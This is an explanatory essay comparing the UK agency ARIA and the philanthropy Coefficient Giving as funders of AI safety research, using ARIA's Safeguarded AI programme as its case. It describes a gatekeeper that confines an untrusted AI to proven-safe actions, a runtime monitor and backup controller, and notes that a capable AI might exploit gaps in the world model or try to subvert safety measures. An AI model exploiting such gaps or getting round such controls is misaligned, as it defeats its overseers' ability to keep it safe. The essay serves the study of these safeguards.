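# Government agencies and philanthropic funders as backers of ambitious AI safety research

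## The funders and the programme that serves as the case

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or the pursuit of aims that nobody intended. Work on unintended aims is called alignment. AI companies fund much of this safety research through their own teams, and philanthropists fund much of the rest. Many of these philanthropists are close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. National research agencies entered the field later. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) did so in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme that David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed around mathematical guarantees for AI systems.

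### Why a company may not pay

A research agenda is a set of connected projects with one goal. It is high-risk if it will probably fail, or if nobody will know for years whether it has worked. An AI company has several reasons to leave such an agenda to others. One is that it may have nothing to sell, because much of what Safeguarded AI set out to make was open-source mathematics and software, which any competitor could use for free. Another is that results may take years. In a revision of the programme's founding document, Dalrymple expected ARIA's research to open new approaches to safety in three to ten years, while companies release new models several times a year.

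The findings might also constrain the company that paid for them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to demonstrate safety to a high standard, with assumptions that regulators can inspect and dispute. A method that made such proofs practical would give regulators a specific requirement to impose. The paper also describes a "safety tax", meaning that the more a precaution costs, the stronger the incentive to skip it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proofs to cost less once the basic tools exist, because each new system could reuse them. If so, the first developer to build the tools bears most of the expense, which is a reason for an outside funder to pay for them.

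Companies may also have declined to fund the agenda because they judged it not worth funding. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, conceded that most people in the field thought quantitative guarantees were either impossible or too slow and not useful enough compared with running the best available models.

### ARIA and Coefficient Giving

The Act creating ARIA became law in February 2022, and the agency was legally established in January 2023. The government committed £800m to it and modelled it on the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, the defence research funder now called DARPA. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) describe that model as one of long programmes, each under one manager with wide autonomy, and a tolerance of failure. The department expected ARIA to achieve only a small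 fraction of its goals and to salvage partial results from the rest. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency until ten years after the Act. They can give it directions on national security grounds, but under the UK government's policy statement on ARIA they do not choose its programmes.

That choice falls largely to programme directors, whom ARIA hires from outside for a fixed term. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* gives the usual term as three years, with a possible extension of two. A director designs a programme around their own scientific idea, picks the projects, and cuts or redirects work along the way. Before the money goes out, the director publishes a programme thesis explaining the bet behind the programme and the reasons for it, and invites criticism.

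ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) lists authorised spending of £183.9m for the year to March 2026, of which the agency spent £152.3m. By then it had 15 programmes, in fields from neurotechnology to climate measurement, so AI safety is a small part of its work. The news site Sifted reported that ARIA will receive £1.22bn from the government between 2027 and 2030.

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, grew out of a partnership in the early 2010s between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, became independent of GiveWell in 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures remains its main source of money, though it also advises other donors. Its staff investigate and recommend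 grants. They also issue requests for proposals (RFPs), which are public calls for applications on topics the funder wants to support. Like ARIA, Coefficient Giving spends most of its money outside AI safety, and its other causes include global health. Smaller private funders of AI safety include the Long-Term Future Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mainly on money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

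### Safeguarded AI as planned in 2024

Dalrymple's thesis started from a weakness of testing. An evaluation puts a finite set of questions to a model and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. An unsafe answer establishes that there is a problem, but a clean result gives little assurance about questions that nobody asked, or about the elaborate ways in which users will combine a model with other software. Dalrymple wanted a stronger condition before anyone put a system to use:

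For every starting condition C in a family I: the probability of an unsafe outcome, given C, is at most p.

The family I can be infinite, so sampling cannot settle the matter and a proof is needed. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the proof into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Grid balancing, one of the uses that Dalrymple had in mind, illustrates what each of them does. In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7bn for 2022/3, so even a small improvement would be worth a good deal. Suppose an AI controller decides every five minutes how much power each generator and battery on a small grid should supply.

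The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the controller's decisions affect the world. Here it would contain equations for the flow of power, the capacity of each line, the rate at which batteries drain, and forecasts of wind and demand. Engineers enter a proposed decision, and the model returns the ways the next hour could go. Some of the uncertainty comes with probabilities, as a wind forecast does. Where there are no sensible odds, such as on how households will react to an unfamiliar tariff, the model allows any reaction within stated limits, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

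The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. "Keep the lights on" is too vague to prove anything about. Dalrymple's sample specification compares what happens under the AI system with what would have happened had it done nothing, and for the grid it might read:

P(a household loses power under the AI controller, and would have kept it had the controller done nothing) < 1/10,000.

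Because of the comparison, a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the controller. But this version covers only households, so a controller could satisfy it while cutting power to a hospital ward. Dalrymple therefore wanted the people affected to help write specifications and decide how much risk to accept.

The **verifier** establishes that the controller meets the specification, given the world model. In the strictest case it does this by formal verification, which is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Such a proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the proof, provided it supplies a proof certificate for the small, trusted program to check. Where no complete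 proof is available, a proven upper limit on the probability of failure is enough.

All of this holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a controller proved safe within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An hour on the grid has twelve five-minute steps. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is about 98.8%, which allows a failure rate more than a hundred times what the specification permits. Meeting the specification's limit of one in 10,000 would take an ε of roughly one in 120,000. Partly for this reason, the design includes a monitor that compares incoming data with the model while the system runs. Because operators cannot just switch a grid's controller off, it also includes a simpler backup controller that takes over when the data and the model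 diverge.

The gatekeeper puts these parts between an AI system and the world, and lets the system act only within limits proved safe. Dalrymple proposed to build it with the help of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Some of them, held to roughly human ability, would read scientific papers and data, talk to experts and propose changes to the world model and the specification. People would review every change. Other models would search for proofs. Training would turn a further model, possibly one far beyond human ability, into a controller that is easier to verify, with cases where a proof failed added to the training material. Only a controller with a valid certificate would go into service. People would need to trust the world model, the specification and the proof checker, but they would not need to understand the controller's inner workings or trust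 its motives.

Dalrymple split the work into three strands, each meant to answer a particular objection. ARIA's documents call them TA1 to TA3, but since a 2026 renumbering "TA2" has meant applications.

The tooling strand addressed the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. It was to produce a common mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs, along with software to store and check them and an interface that a grid engineer without advanced mathematics could use. Models from different fields had to work together so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model.

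The machine-learning strand was meant to show that a provably safe system could be competitive, which a sceptic could doubt even if specification were possible. It was to produce a trained controller that, in simulation, had proven safety bounds and still beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience. Dalrymple planned to give the work to a single institution, preferably in the UK and under tight security, because the same techniques could make powerful AI easier to misuse. ARIA dropped this strand in late 2025, and Dalrymple explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

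The applications strand addressed the prediction that no one would use such systems even if they worked. Two to four full teams would each work in a field such as energy, telecommunications or clinical trials, and the strand was to end with an organisation running a safeguarded system in live operation. Dalrymple looked for fields that scientists already understood in principle, that had existing methods to compare against, and where better control would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Dalrymple thought success in any one strand would justify the programme.

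### The political aim

The demonstrations were also meant to help build a consensus that companies and governments should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start and has since succeeded Dalrymple as its director, describes this original hope in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. Dalrymple had supported this hope with a small game-theory model. Two rivals each choose between a "safe" path, on which they use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees, and a "mainstream" path without them. The payoffs below run from 0 for a catastrophic accident to 1 for winning the race with unconstrained AI that turns out to be aligned.

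| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

With these numbers, the safe path is the better choice if the rival also takes it, and a bad one otherwise. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable once each side expects it of the other. Dalrymple hoped to change expectations. In the revision of the thesis, Dalrymple guessed that people currently expected the safe path to need 30 years of research and to yield 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. A successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would be enough to make cooperation rational in the model.

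The table rests on rough assumptions, most importantly that the mainstream path has a 50% chance of catastrophe and the safe one 0.6%. If the mainstream risk is below about a third and the other figures stay the same, defecting is the better choice even against a cooperating rival, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Building a working grid controller would not establish how large that risk is. To achieve the political aim, Dalrymple therefore had to persuade people both that the method was feasible and of how dangerous the alternative was, and ARIA's money went mainly to the first.

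Whether a public agency is the right backer for a plan like this depends on how it compares with a philanthropic funder on agenda selection (who chooses what to fund, and on what grounds), scale, speed, and accountability for the result.

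## Choosing which agenda to fund

The economic case for public money is that private firms underinvest in research, a point on which scholars broadly agree, according to Goldstein and Kearney (2024) in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*. Like tools that competitors can use for free, safety knowledge is what economists call a public good, because one laboratory can use it without taking it away from another, and it also makes people safer who never paid for it.

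That would justify money from anyone who does not need a profit, including philanthropists, who already give some. The argument for a state funder in particular is independence. A researcher who thinks AI companies have the wrong approach to safety will struggle to raise money from them, and has had few other places to ask. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, name Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as the main grantmaker for work on extreme AI risks, with $330m in grants by 2023. They think the money let it apply its own strategic preferences across the whole field. A tax-funded agency could back an agenda that both the companies and the main donor consider a mistake.

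Sceptics within the AI safety community doubt that a government would pick the right agenda. Experts disagree about which alignment research is promising, so an official with no background in the subject has no basis for choosing and may fund whatever is labelled "AI safety". In other fields, an agency can set a target. When ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, ran a programme on car batteries in 2010, it asked for systems costing at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual price was $800 to $1,200. Nobody knows how to set a comparable target for alignment. Some sceptics make a partial exception for agencies on the DARPA model, which start many projects and drop most of them, but only where there are clear targets. The usual reply is that a government can get experts to allocate the money, and ARIA has taken this further than most public funders by giving the choice to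 one expert at a time.

### How ARIA chooses

Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, and Matt Clifford, its chair, explained ARIA's procedure to MPs in evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). ARIA first advertises openly for programme directors and hires them in groups. Gur said it looks for technical depth, but also for independence of thought and a willingness to adapt, because a director's first job is to discover an opportunity. ARIA told its second group to come back with at least one idea besides the one they had arrived with. Jenny Read, a vision scientist in the first group, had expected to work on vision for robots but decided after talking to researchers that the real need was hardware.

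Dalrymple, also in the first group, arrived with a much more developed plan. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a supporter's post from the time of the thesis, describes him as a programme director who would grant between £10m and £50m "to pursue his research agenda".

The next step is the programme thesis, which anyone can comment on through an online form. Read's *Robotic Dexterity* carries ARIA's standard notice that the document is an early formulation and not yet a funding opportunity. Dalrymple published a first version of his thesis in February 2024 and revised it after comments and talks with experts. The thesis also lists what ARIA wants from any programme: a capability that would change people's view of what is possible, that could bring very large social and economic returns, and that nobody is likely to achieve without ARIA.

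The director then asks for a budget and permission to launch, and has to show that they have dealt with the ethical questions. The chief executive decides. Gur told the MPs that ARIA had six or seven programmes planned for the next six months and that at least one would probably not be good enough in time. The board debates how much risk the agency should take overall but stays out of individual programmes. Clifford described a test for every programme, which is that its success should justify ARIA's existence even if everything else failed.

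Once the programme has its budget, the director picks the projects and the chief executive signs them off. Outside reviewers comment on proposals but do not decide. Gur recalled reviewers who insisted that ARIA fund the applicant with the best record in the field, and a director who preferred a postdoctoral researcher whose idea was closer to the programme's thesis.

The MP Allison Gardner asked whether the expert committee overseeing ARIA's climate-cooling programme could stop a project. Gur said it could not, and that this was deliberate, because a committee with that power would have to be conservative and would "go to the lowest common denominator", which would narrow the agency's range of research. Instead, the committee sees every proposal ARIA means to fund, advises the chief executive, and can publish its concerns at any time without permission.

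This procedure partly answers the sceptics, who doubted that a government would have proposals on formal verification read by someone who understands the subject. But somebody at ARIA first had to choose Dalrymple, whose agenda most of the field doubted, and that person faced the problem the sceptics describe. The later stages have also removed very little, so for the first eight directors, getting the job nearly meant getting the budget. Clifford had feared that they would produce perhaps four programmes, but he told the committee that so far every director had produced one.

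Hiring may still be easier than choosing an agenda. An interviewer can find out whether a candidate answers objections well and changes their mind for good reasons, without knowing whether the candidate's theory is true. But people who are confidently wrong often think independently too. ARIA spreads its funding across subjects as far apart as neurotechnology and crops, so a breakthrough in plant biology might justify the agency's budget, but it would do nothing for alignment if Dalrymple's agenda was the wrong one.

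### Evidence on letting individuals choose

ARPA-E collects outside reviews of every full proposal and then lets the director overrule them, which gave Goldstein and Kearney a rare chance to see how directors use this freedom. They studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. An average of three reviewers had scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and ARPA-E had selected 31% of the proposals. To find out how much the directors' discretion mattered, they compared the actual selections with those that scores alone would have produced. If a programme selected nine proposals, for example, they identified the nine with the highest average scores and called any selected proposal outside that group "promoted".

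Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. An extra point on the average review score went with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, less than half the effect it would have had if ARPA-E had ranked proposals by score. Among proposals with the same average, directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. Having at least one enthusiastic reviewer seemed to be what mattered, and a hostile review did little harm. After allowing for the score, directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative".

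The promoted projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest such as private investment. Goldstein and Kearney interpret this as a sign that directors took on more uncertainty without hurting short-term results, but the evidence for that is limited. With only 165 projects, the results are compatible with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to file a patent application. Projects with an especially low minimum score did file fewer applications. No one could observe how the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have performed, and they might have done better than either group. The case for this kind of funding also rests on a few huge successes decades later, which five years of data can't capture.

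A better-known study, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), examined the freedom funders give researchers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US foundation, funds biomedical scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, mostly pays for specified projects on shorter terms. The study compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied largely on NIH-style grants, weighting the data so that the two groups had similar earlier records. It estimated that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work.

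The blog Nintil suspects that the effect is too large to be true and questions whether the approach would work beyond the narrow elite that Hughes selects. Even taken at face value, the study offers little support for state funding, because the private foundation took the risks while the government was cautious. It also supports only part of ARIA's method. Hughes leaves its scientists alone for years, whereas ARIA gives the freedom to the director, who reviews every project each quarter and can close it.

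How much of this applies to alignment depends on whether a funder can learn from its mistakes. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue that the ARPA model suits research with a practical mission on early-stage technologies where progress could soon speed up. Safeguarded AI's software tools fit that description quite well. People can try them and see whether a proof that used to take a month now takes a day. It is harder to tell whether the tools make a catastrophe less likely. As Campos and Schiff point out, funders trying to prevent an event that has never happened must rely on indirect indicators, and they choose those indicators using the same strategic views they would like to test. Their example is Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI. Critics think it helped to speed up AI development, while defenders think that OpenAI would have found the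 money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety. The main reason to be careful about applying both studies to alignment is that an alignment funder, public or private, may never find out that it backed a bad project, whereas an ARPA-E director who backs a bad battery does.

### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient Giving's staff study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and look for work that would make one less likely, including measurements of what AI systems can do, technical and policy safeguards, and training for people entering the field. No single director sets the agenda around one thesis. Staff sometimes approach promising groups directly and sometimes publish a request for proposals. Their 2025 request for technical safety research, worth about $40m, listed 21 topics, including entirely new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than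 people. Staff recommend grants, and Good Ventures or another donor decides whether to fund them.

Both funders rely heavily on the judgement of a few specialists. ARIA assesses proposals by how well they serve a plan it has already adopted. Coefficient Giving considers whether a grant does more good than other grants it could make. This leaves room for many agendas at once, but makes nobody responsible for coordinating them.

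Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that its donor Good Ventures sometimes declines opportunities that the staff consider outstanding, possibly including some conservative groups working on AI policy. The staff can take such opportunities to other donors, and say they advise more than 20 individuals who give significant amounts to AI safety. They also concede that philanthropic money in the field is concentrated in their hands and those of Good Ventures, and that other funders can correct their blind spots. For example, they say they were slow to act as improving AI systems made technical safety research more valuable, and were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a separate pooled fund, had already been paying for some of that work.

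The article is an appeal to new donors, so the organization behind it had a reason to dwell on the gaps. It estimates that it can usually offer an outside donor grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, a figure one would expect in an appeal. Its admission about being slow is more persuasive, because it is unflattering and the organization had already made it in its 2024 annual review.

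Advocates for AI regulation complain instead that grantmakers favour research over advocacy. Many grantmakers used to be researchers, so they find research proposals easier to appreciate, and few use written scoring criteria that might reveal this preference. The advocates may well be right, but ARIA would not help them. Gur told MPs that ARIA should not be a political organisation, and that it exists to create technical options for elected politicians to choose between. As a second funder with a separate source of money, ARIA is a check on some of Coefficient Giving's blind spots, but it tilts overall funding further towards research.

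### What a proof can cover

The main technical objection to Safeguarded AI is that a proof covers a model of the world, and the harm would happen in the world. Suppose an AI system proposes a decision *a*. Write M(*a*) for all the outcomes that the model allows after *a*, and R(*a*) for all the outcomes that could really follow. The verifier can prove that:

M(*a*) ⊆ Safe

In words, every outcome in the model is acceptable. People on the grid care whether R(*a*) ⊆ Safe, which follows only if R(*a*) ⊆ M(*a*), meaning that the model includes everything that could really happen. No mathematical proof can settle that last condition, because it is a claim about cables, weather and people. A model might describe every power line correctly but omit the possibility that somebody feeds the controller false meter readings. A very capable AI system makes this problem worse, because it may find the places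 where the model is wrong while searching hard for good results inside it.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can be useful without predicting the world exactly. Wide limits on uncertain quantities, such as household demand, make M(*a*) larger, so it is more likely to contain what actually happens. The monitor and the backup controller are meant to handle cases that still fall outside it.

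This is a good reply, but as M(*a*) grows, fewer decisions remain for which every outcome is safe, and a gatekeeper with a cautious enough model would not let the AI system do anything. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can write a model for a particular use that is broad enough to be true but narrow enough to permit useful action. This seems plausible for a power grid, because its physics is well known and operators already plan for the sudden loss of any large component. It is hard to see what the limits would be for an AI system that negotiates with people or designs new organisms.

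A conventional public funder that ranked proposals by average score would probably have rejected the agenda, because so many experts doubted it. ARIA's method is designed for such cases. The director's support alone is enough, and Clifford's test depends on the size of the potential benefit and hardly at all on the odds of success. The test works less well for alignment than for crops, though. Preventing an AI catastrophe would justify almost any agency's existence, so nearly every alignment agenda passes, including ones that contradict each other.

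Coefficient Giving's staff would also have had to consider the chance of success. A small chance of a very large benefit can still justify a grant, but it competes with cheaper work that might produce results sooner, such as Redwood Research's work on keeping safety measures effective even if an AI system tries to subvert them. Coefficient Giving ranks that work among the most promising directions it knows. My best guess is that its method would have led to a grant for part of Dalrymple's agenda, probably the tools, with the rest left until the tools had worked.

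### Whether only a state would pay

ARIA's third condition, that nobody else is likely to do the work, is the easiest to check against events. Coefficient Giving has provided an undisclosed amount of funding to Theorem, which develops formal verification for code written by AI systems. Theorem began as a research nonprofit and is now a start-up backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor. Both philanthropists and venture capitalists will therefore fund formal verification, at least when it can lead to a product.

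Theorem is working on a narrower problem than Dalrymple. A specification for payment software mostly concerns what the software does, so the proof doesn't need a model of storms or household behaviour, and the objection about the real world is much weaker. Theorem's work overlaps with ARIA's tooling strand.

LawZero comes closer to the whole ambition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched this nonprofit in June 2025 with about $30m from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. That is less than half of Safeguarded AI's budget, but a large sum for a single unproven agenda. Bengio wants to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used to estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and to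 block the action if the probability is too high. This is much like Dalrymple's gatekeeper, except that it would rely on an estimate instead of a proven limit.

Private donors do back risky, long-range alignment agendas, so the general claim that only a state would do so is false. LawZero is weaker evidence about whether donors would have backed Safeguarded AI itself, because its donors may have been following the state's lead. Bengio co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and became the ARIA programme's scientific director in 2024, and the donors gave their money more than a year after ARIA had published its thesis. In neither case did a donor fund the part of the plan that experts doubted most, the shared mathematical language for modelling the physical world.

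## Committing the money: how much and how fast

ARIA set aside £59m for Safeguarded AI before any project had begun. Ammann's revised thesis dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, which gives:

£59m ÷ 3.5 years ≈ £17m a year

At launch ARIA gave the period as four years, which would make it nearer £15m.

Coefficient Giving published 226 AI safety grants for 2025, averaging $1.8m and totalling about $400m. That total is roughly £300m at October 2026 exchange rates ($1.34 to the pound), almost 18 times ARIA's yearly figure.

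Coefficient Giving's total also covers policy work, training courses and data on AI trends, while ARIA's goes to a single agenda. A fairer comparison is with Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which according to the blog The Counterfactual gave away $140m in a year with three investigators. That is still about six times ARIA's rate, but it is spread across many competing agendas. For one agenda, ARIA's £59m is very large, equal to about 45 average Coefficient Giving grants.

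The staffing differs as much as the money. Each of those three investigators handled about £35m in a year, twice what the whole Safeguarded AI programme has available. With less money to manage and the help of a technical specialist and support staff, Dalrymple could follow each project much more closely.

### Where ARIA's money went

ARIA funded theory first, because Dalrymple thought most of the thesis depended on whether the mathematical language could be made to work. The first call offered up to £3.5m for a year, and ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It now lists 22 theory projects. Later calls funded software, work on law and public deliberation, and applications.

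| Part of the programme | Teams | Sum offered or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | 22 | £3.5m, then an estimated £1.9m |
| Tooling: software platform | 3 to 6 planned | £14.2m |
| Tooling: law, ethics and public deliberation | 6 | £3.4m |
| Tooling: money moved from machine learning | not specified | £18m |
| Machine learning: planning grants | up to 5 | £1m |
| Applications: cybersecurity | 8 | £22m |

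If ARIA spent all of both theory sums, the 22 projects received an average of about £245,000. The cybersecurity projects average £2.75m, 11 times as much. The theory money mostly pays for a few academics' time, and Dalrymple was willing to buy more than 80% of a senior academic's time so they could concentrate on the project. The cybersecurity teams have to build software fit for everyday use and prove that it is secure.

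The sums in the table total £64m, which is more than the budget even without the nine teams that ARIA chose for the first round of applications. Some calls must have paid out less than they offered, unless ARIA has added money or counted some of it twice. The figures are therefore better evidence of ARIA's priorities than of its spending. Almost two-thirds of the total is for tooling and about a third is for cybersecurity.

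### How long it takes

A funder can be slow to recognise what is worth funding or slow to answer applicants. Dalrymple published the thesis in February 2024 and opened the first call on 11 April. Decisions were due on 10 July, and signed contracts within another eight weeks. On this timetable, the first selections would come five months after the thesis was published, and contracts after about seven. Counting from ARIA's legal creation in January 2023 adds 13 months, during which the agency had to hire its directors.

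Dalrymple expected to choose the software teams in May 2025, 15 months after the thesis, because they had to implement a language that the theorists were still inventing. Under the plan Dalrymple published in April 2025, the theorists would hand over a full specification in September 2026, and the software teams would finish in August or September 2027. Application teams were to deliver working products or pilots by the end of 2027, which left them only about four months with the finished tools, though they would have seen earlier versions.

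Applicants themselves were to get an answer fairly quickly:

| ARIA call | Applications closed | Decision due | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 28 May 2024 | 10 July 2024 | 6 weeks |
| Software platform | 9 April 2025 | 7 May 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Machine learning, planning grants | 30 April 2025 | 30 May 2025 | 4 weeks |

These are planned dates, and contracts could take another four to eight weeks. Other calls seem to have run slower. The call for work on law and public deliberation closed on 2 January 2025, and three months later ARIA was still selecting teams or negotiating with them. The first applications call closed on 2 October 2024, and the University of Oxford (2025) announced its two awards on 10 April, though it may have known about them for some time.

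Coefficient Giving asked applicants for much less at the start. Its 2025 request for technical safety research began with a 300-word expression of interest, which it encouraged people to send even if they were unsure that their project fitted. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* put the likely spending at $40m over five months, a rate at which ARIA's £59m would last ten months. Substantially more was available if the applications were good enough.

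Private funders are not always faster than ARIA, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November. Manifund, by contrast, can complete a grant in days because it lets grantmakers decide on their own. Its 234 grants in 2025 totaled about $6m, an average of $26,000 each, so a single mistake costs little.

Coefficient Giving had the money and a quick way to hand it out, but it has admitted that it was slow to notice the need. In October 2025 it still described itself as "playing catch-up" on technical research. ARIA had opened its first alignment call about a year before the $40m request. That does not prove that public agencies notice sooner, because ARIA happened to hire someone who already had a plan. Its first group of directors might as easily have had no interest in AI.

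### A group that needs £3m

Suppose a group of eight researchers and engineers in Britain wants £1m a year for three years to build software that proves AI-written programs correct, and is ready to apply at the end of 2026.

The group's best chance at ARIA would have been the software platform call of early 2025. It offered £14.2m to be split among three to six teams, an average of £2.4m to £4.7m each, for 27 to 30 months, with a review after the first 12 that could end the project. That call has closed, and Ammann reported in May 2026 that the tooling strand had no money left to award. The cybersecurity call is still open. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the call, lists £2.5m to £3.5m per team, which is about the right amount, but too little time remains to spend it. If the deadline were the end of January 2027, and ARIA took six weeks to make a decision and eight to agree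 a contract, the group would start in May, eight months before the programme ends. Unless ARIA lets the project run on, a team of this size could spend only about £700,000 of its £3m. ARIA also reviews applications in quarterly batches and may make no awards in a given quarter.

The group would be asking Coefficient Giving for $4m, a little over twice its average grant. That is plausible for an established team but less so for a new one. A decision would probably take about three months from first contact. No programme end date would prevent the grant, but the group may not want to take the whole sum from one donor. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want most of their income to come from elsewhere, and the funder has sometimes offered to match what other donors give. If the group took no more than half from Coefficient Giving, it would still have to find £1.5m.

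Manifund could not provide the full $4m, which is two-thirds of all it gave in 2025, but it could pay for the months before the larger grants arrive. If one of its grantmakers liked the idea, $50,000 might let the group's founder leave a job and build a prototype, which would also strengthen the other two applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose average grant was about $390,000 in 2025, could cover roughly a third of a year.

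For this group, philanthropic funding takes longer to assemble but can last three years, while ARIA would cover the full cost for a short time. A fixed-term programme like ARIA's is most useful to teams that apply near its start. In early 2025, a new ARIA team could expect more than two years of money from a single application, which would have changed this comparison.

### Public and private money together

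Some funders have avoided the choice by pooling their money. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The grants site Granted AI reports that the project began at £15m, with backing from Canada's AI safety institute, the research organisation CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and the AI company Anthropic. It then grew to £27m, with £5.6m from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several philanthropic organisations. It made 60 grants from about 800 applications, with an average grant of £450,000. The imaginary group would need almost seven grants of that size.

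OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the total, for research that may find fault with OpenAI's own methods. The institute selects the projects, so OpenAI's critics do not have to persuade OpenAI to fund them. This protection depends on the institute's willingness to displease a donor it may want to ask for more money.

In the United States, Open Philanthropy worked through an existing public funder, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's basic research. In 2023, NSF announced a $20m programme with Open Philanthropy called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It asked for ways to establish with high confidence that systems trained on data are safe, a subject close to Dalrymple's. NSF assessed proposals through its normal peer review. This arrangement gives a donor access to university researchers who don't follow effective altruism forums, but the donor gives up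 most of its say over who gets the money. It also relies on the kind of review panel that ARIA was set up to avoid, so it suits a donor who wants more people in the field better than one who wants to back an unpopular idea.

ARIA planned a third arrangement for the machine-learning strand before cancelling it. One non-profit would have received £18m, but only if it had pledges of at least £3.6m from other funders. ARIA would have chosen the organisation, and the pledges would have been evidence that others believed in it too. The requirement could also have given donors a veto, because a team that ARIA liked could not have qualified without any donor support.

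### What public money adds now

Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing so fast that ARIA's share is becoming very small. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* puts the funder's giving in the field at more than $450m over nearly a decade, up to about May 2025. Open Philanthropy's published grants for 2025 alone come close to that total, though the two counts overlap by a few months. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60m in 2025, and its running total rose by $177m in the first half of 2026.

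One rough forecast is that Coefficient Giving will make $1bn of AI safety grants in 2026, as much as it gave to all causes in 2025. Even if it only matched its 2025 AI safety grants, ARIA's £17m would be about 6% of that total.

More money may not produce much more research. The blog The Counterfactual argues that a field of a few thousand people cannot absorb billions in research funding, and proposes spending most of the money on media campaigns and lobbying. Its author wants political spending and so has reason to stress the limits of research, but the shortage of grantmakers does seem real. The blog estimates that the whole field has 30 to 60 of them. It also quotes Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving, who says that a lack of grantmakers still often holds his team back, even though the team tripled both its headcount and its grants in a year without an apparent fall in quality.

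ARIA helps a little with both shortages. It hired and supported its own grantmakers, and its theory projects went largely to specialists in logic, probability and category theory (the mathematical study of how structures fit together) at universities such as Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn. Most of their project titles resemble those of ordinary mathematics research. Some recipients, such as the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, were already in the field, and philanthropists could have found them without ARIA.

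The source of the new philanthropic money strengthens the case for an independent public funder. The OpenAI Foundation holds about $180bn of equity in OpenAI, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If these fortunes come to pay for most safety research, researchers who criticise the companies will depend on the companies' owners for funding. The donations would also shrink if AI shares fell. A public agency answers to politicians, but its budget does not depend on OpenAI's valuation.

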